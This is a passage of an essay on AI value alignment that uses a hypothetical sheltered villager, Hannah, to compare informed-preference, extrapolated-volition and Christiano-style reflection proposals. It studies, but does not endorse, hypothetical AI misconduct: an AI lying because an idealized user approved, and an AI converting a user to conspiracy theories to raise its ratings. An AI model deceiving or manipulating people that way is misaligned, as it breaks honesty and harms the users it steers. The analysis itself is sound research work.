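| Facts bearing on her present aims | What doctors could do for her children, and how people who left are getting on | Any idea of things she has never thought of wanting |
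| All facts that words can convey | Also where the book came from, and everything else that she could read or hear | What life outside is like |
| First-hand knowledge of every life | What it is like to stay, and to leave in many different ways | A view of each life unaffected by the others |
| A vote among partly informed versions of her | In each version, the life that version led | In each version, the lives that the others led |
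| The power to choose what to learn | Whatever she decides to look into | Whatever she decides to leave alone |

### Facts that serve her present aims

If Hannah knew only the facts that bear on her present aims, she would probably stay, marry the neighbour and take her children to a doctor. This is an improvement, since it could save a child's life without requiring her to become a different person. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out more generally that an AI could avoid many errors by following the preferences people would have if they were informed and good at choosing means to their ends.

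Gabriel adds that, if Hume is right, a fully informed person could still have any goal, including harming themselves or others. If Hannah wanted to starve herself as a penance, learning exactly what hunger does to the body might not change her mind. Gabriel therefore thinks an AI may need further limits on what it does, even when it follows well-informed preferences.

Another objection is that Hannah's aims depend on what the community offered her. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Hannah has never wanted to be a nurse, perhaps because no woman she knows has been one. The AI would have no reason to mention the hospital's training course, since the course serves none of her aims.

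It is also unclear whether the truth about the holy book bears on Hannah's aims. It does if she wants to please God, because she may be following the wrong instructions, but it may not if she wants to live by the book, since she can do that whoever wrote it. She has probably never distinguished these two aims, so a designer who had to write one of them down could unintentionally decide whether she kept her faith. The same question arises for Noggle's idea of protecting a person's core concerns, because Hannah's core might be devotion to God or devotion to the book.

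### Every fact that words can convey

In Arbital's version of extrapolated volition, Hannah would know every fact the AI knew. She would learn about the founder, the nursing course, and how every former member of the community had fared.

If she learned one fact a second without sleeping, she would know about 2.2 billion facts after seventy years, which is less than one fact about each person now alive. So an AI that gave her all the facts would also have to give her a very different mind, and Carlsmith's doubts about galaxy Joe would apply. It could avoid this by giving her only the facts that would affect her decision. But how a fact affects her may depend on what she already knows, so the AI would have to choose an order before it could choose the facts.

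Velleman's point about presentation applies too. "The founder copied the book" and "the founder drew on earlier writing" might describe the same events, but the first seems more likely to end her faith. Even if both would end it, losing her faith wouldn't settle whether she should leave. Almost everyone she loves lives in the village. She would have read that former members miss their families and enjoy their freedom, but she wouldn't know how either feeling compares with her present life.

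*Position* (2026), whose full title urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that coherent extrapolated volition requires someone to solve the whole extrapolation problem, because what humanity would want remains the test of a correct answer. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals needs. Accuracy is already implicit in the words "if we knew more", and people can check it today, as a scholar could by comparing the holy book with the novel. Nobody can check in the same way whether a fully informed Hannah would leave.

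They also point out that an AI following extrapolated wishes would deceive people if it concluded that their idealized selves approved. Suppose the informed Hannah thinks it would have been kinder never to find out about the founder. An AI that deferred to her might lie when the actual Hannah asked where the book came from. The proposed floor would forbid the lie, whatever the informed Hannah wanted. This rule seems sound, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether anyone should raise the subject if she never asks.

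### Living every life

To give Hannah first-hand knowledge, the AI would have her live as a wife in the village, as a nurse in the city, and so on. Sobel's objection applies, and in her case the distortion would tend to favour leaving the village, whether or not leaving would suit her. Once Hannah had lived as an atheist, she couldn't live or remember the village life without doubts, as her mother lives it. She could still live most of the outside lives much as other people do, because few of them depend on never having heard of the village.

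Some people will say this is insight rather than distortion, because contentment that depends on a false belief isn't worth much. They may be right, but that is a judgment about which lives are good, and a subjectivist is supposed to leave such judgments to Hannah.

Carlsmith describes a further danger, which doesn't depend on one life spoiling another. Nearly everyone who spends time in a machine that induces bliss might come to regard that bliss as the highest good, because the pleasure is so strong. If Hannah's possible lives include one in such a machine, her informed self may want that life more than the one in the village or the hospital. She could see this as an addiction or as the discovery of how good pleasure really is. Leaving the machine off the list would avoid the problem, but someone would have to decide to exclude it, and the rule that she should know every life gives no reason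 to do so.

### A vote among her possible selves

The AI could instead consult many Hannahs who had each lived one life, as Muehlhauser and crazy88 proposed. As with the nuns and the trader, the result may depend on how it chooses them. Suppose that, left to herself, Hannah has a 95 per cent chance of staying in the village. If the AI chooses 100 Hannahs in proportion to how likely each life is, 95 of them will have stayed, and most will probably vote for staying. If it chooses one Hannah for each kind of life she could lead, it may find three kinds in the village and fifty outside, and the vote will go against staying.

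Appointing likely selves keeps the parliament close to the actual Hannah, but those selves also inherit the restrictions that made the other lives unlikely. Appointing one self for each kind of life removes the influence of those restrictions, but the result then depends on whether nursing and midwifery count as two kinds of life or one. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could justify one set of procedures as the best for any such parliament without relying on their own values.

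The AI could act only where the two parliaments agreed. If every member first learned the basic facts about medicine, nearly all of them might want Hannah's children to see a doctor and want her to be able to visit her sisters if she left. The AI could then do something useful while leaving Hannah to decide where to live. But members who had spent sixty years obeying the elders might still refuse the doctor, and the AI would have to decide how large a majority it needed to overrule them.

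### Letting her choose what to learn

The remaining specification lets the person herself choose what information she gets. In 2012 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, described a way to define an AI's goal by what someone would decide after reflecting for as long as she liked.

1. Someone uses brain scans to define a mathematical model of a particular person, precise enough to fix how she would respond to anything.
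2. The definition places this model in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power.
3. The simulated person thinks, studies and builds whatever she wants there.
4. She eventually outputs a number, and the AI in the real world acts so as to make that number as high as it can.

The number can depend on the AI's conduct because the simulated person has enough computing power to work out what the AI would do and can reward conduct she approves of. The AI can reason about the likely result without running the simulation, much as you can predict that a friend would object to torture without simulating her brain.

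In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered his formalization as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

Hannah might begin by building a chapel. She could recreate her mother and the elders for company, and ask them what to study. They would be unlikely to suggest the founder's private papers. After a thousand years of reflection she might know a lot about theology and still believe that doctors are harmful. Or she might get bored on the second day, open a history book and lose her faith within a week.

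Participants in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, raised this sort of worry. One pointed out that someone who has to create her surroundings from scratch may change a great deal because of her first few choices. Another asked how clever and sensible the person would have to be at the start for the plan to work. A participant also imagined a person who is shut in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer, and who gives the wrong answer out of spite.

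Christiano answered that the simulated person could make herself a very pleasant place to work and fill it with colleagues. This deals with the spite better than with the accidents of her early choices. He conceded that her values might shift in other ways. For example, she would soon realise that she existed only in a hypothetical situation, and this might change how much she thought such people mattered. She therefore learns at least one striking thing that she didn't choose to learn and that isn't true of the actual Hannah.

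The post *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* complained that Christiano had only formalized a way to hand the problem over to simulated people. It called for researchers to work out for themselves how to idealize a human decision procedure. The complaint is fair, but handing over the question of what Hannah should know has the advantage that no designer has to decide whether the founder's papers are relevant.

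The proposal is also open to Carlsmith's objection that people can choose badly how to inform themselves. If Hannah never opens the papers, we can accept her answer, although it may rest on beliefs that ten minutes' reading would have corrected. Or we can require her to open them, but then we are choosing what she learns, and the proposal becomes one of the other specifications.

Christiano later preferred a version that relies less on strange hypothetical people. The AI consults people in a future it might actually bring about, protects them while they think, and asks them only what they want their own future to look like. They can pass the question on to people further in the future. These people would be much more like the actual Hannah, which should reduce Rosati's worry. But Christiano noticed that they might have a reason not to be candid. If Hannah at fifty thinks she should have left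 the village at nineteen and says so, the AI may choose a future in which she leaves, and then her six children will never exist.

### When informing someone looks like manipulating her

So far the AI has only predicted what Hannah would want. If it also talks to her, it can change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal model of such cases, in which θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. At each step, the AI acts and the person's state may change. She can rate the same step differently in different states.

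In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the idea and rates the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at 100. If *r*(*t*, θ) is the rating that someone in state θ gives to step *t*, an AI that tries to please Bob as he is at each moment will maximize

Σₜ *r*(*t*, θₜ).

Over three steps, showing him conspiracies scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. In any run of more than two steps, the AI does best on this measure by converting him. An AI could instead go by his initial state throughout and maximize

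Σₜ *r*(*t*, θ₀).

The AI would then leave Bob alone, which seems right. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would make the AI keep feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely.

The same numbers also fit a different story. Hannah has been taught to fear books from outside, so she rates the first one at −100. Reading it makes her curious, and she rates each later one at 100. Many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone would be glad if it lent Hannah a book. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point, that a different story with an identical mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. They conclude that the structure alone may not identify the right goal for the AI.

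The conspiracy theories are false, while we are supposing that the books are true. This difference is a good reason to care about what information a changed preference is based on, but it doesn't cover every case, since Carlsmith's novel contained no falsehoods either.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what an AI should do when people's preferences change. They found that each one either encourages influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

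Even with a record of every choice, researchers can find it hard to tell whether a real change in someone's preferences is an improvement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes two groups of participants whose moral decisions came to depend on fewer features of each case over repeated sessions. Perhaps they had stopped paying attention to some of the information, in which case an AI should probably follow their earlier, more careful decisions. Or perhaps they had worked out what mattered to them, and the later decisions were the well-formed ones. The paper concludes that an AI can't choose between the earlier and later preferences without understanding why they changed.

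Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use cases like these to argue that informed preferences are a limited guide for AI. If a person changes her mind because she has learned something, it makes sense for an AI to aim at what she would want once she had learned it. But people's preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort, or taking up a new way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such changes don't make preferences any more informed than before, so asking what a person would want if she were informed doesn't help an AI in these cases.

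### Giving the information to the person herself

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest that a general-purpose AI should aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy a person's actual or extrapolated preferences. A good assistant would be wary of extrapolating what someone wants from one situation to another. When a choice was so hard that the options seemed incomparable, it would help the person make the most informed choice they could, without claiming to know which option was best. In Hannah's case, it would tell her about the nursing course and let her decide.

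This avoids many of the difficulties with informed selves. The actual Hannah learns the facts, so she clearly speaks for herself, and nobody has to imagine her knowing more than a person can. The assistant's task is also much easier, because it doesn't have to predict what she would think after fifty years. But she may know very little when she decides. The assistant also has to choose what to tell her first, and she may never get to the rest.

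Some researchers are already trying a modest form of this. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model leads people through a reflective conversation to help them work out what they want from an AI. It cites earlier research in which people who reflected on trade-offs stated more stable preferences. Stability is some evidence that a preference isn't just a passing reaction, but it doesn't show that the preference is well informed. Hannah's view of doctors, for example, has been stable since childhood.

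An AI that learns Hannah's preferences once and never updates them could also make it harder for her to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalized assistant usually targets a user's current preferences, and so fails to allow for changes in the user or in society. If everyone in the village had such an assistant, the villagers might mostly hear what already fit the elders' teaching.

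Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether people always have a preference before someone asks about it. They review evidence from psychology and economics that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the wording and order of questions can change the result. They conclude that asking people what they want also influences them. They would therefore judge an AI by how it affects the development of people's preferences over time. Among other things, they want people to endorse that development on reflection, and they want it to have a sound basis in knowledge and be protected from manipulation.

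These aims can conflict when someone starts out as sheltered as Hannah. If an assistant asks whether she has ever thought of becoming a nurse, the question tells her that women can be nurses. If it waits for her to bring up the subject, the elders' teaching will go on shaping what she wants. She might be grateful for the question ten years later, but she might equally become a contented grandmother in the village who is glad nobody asked.
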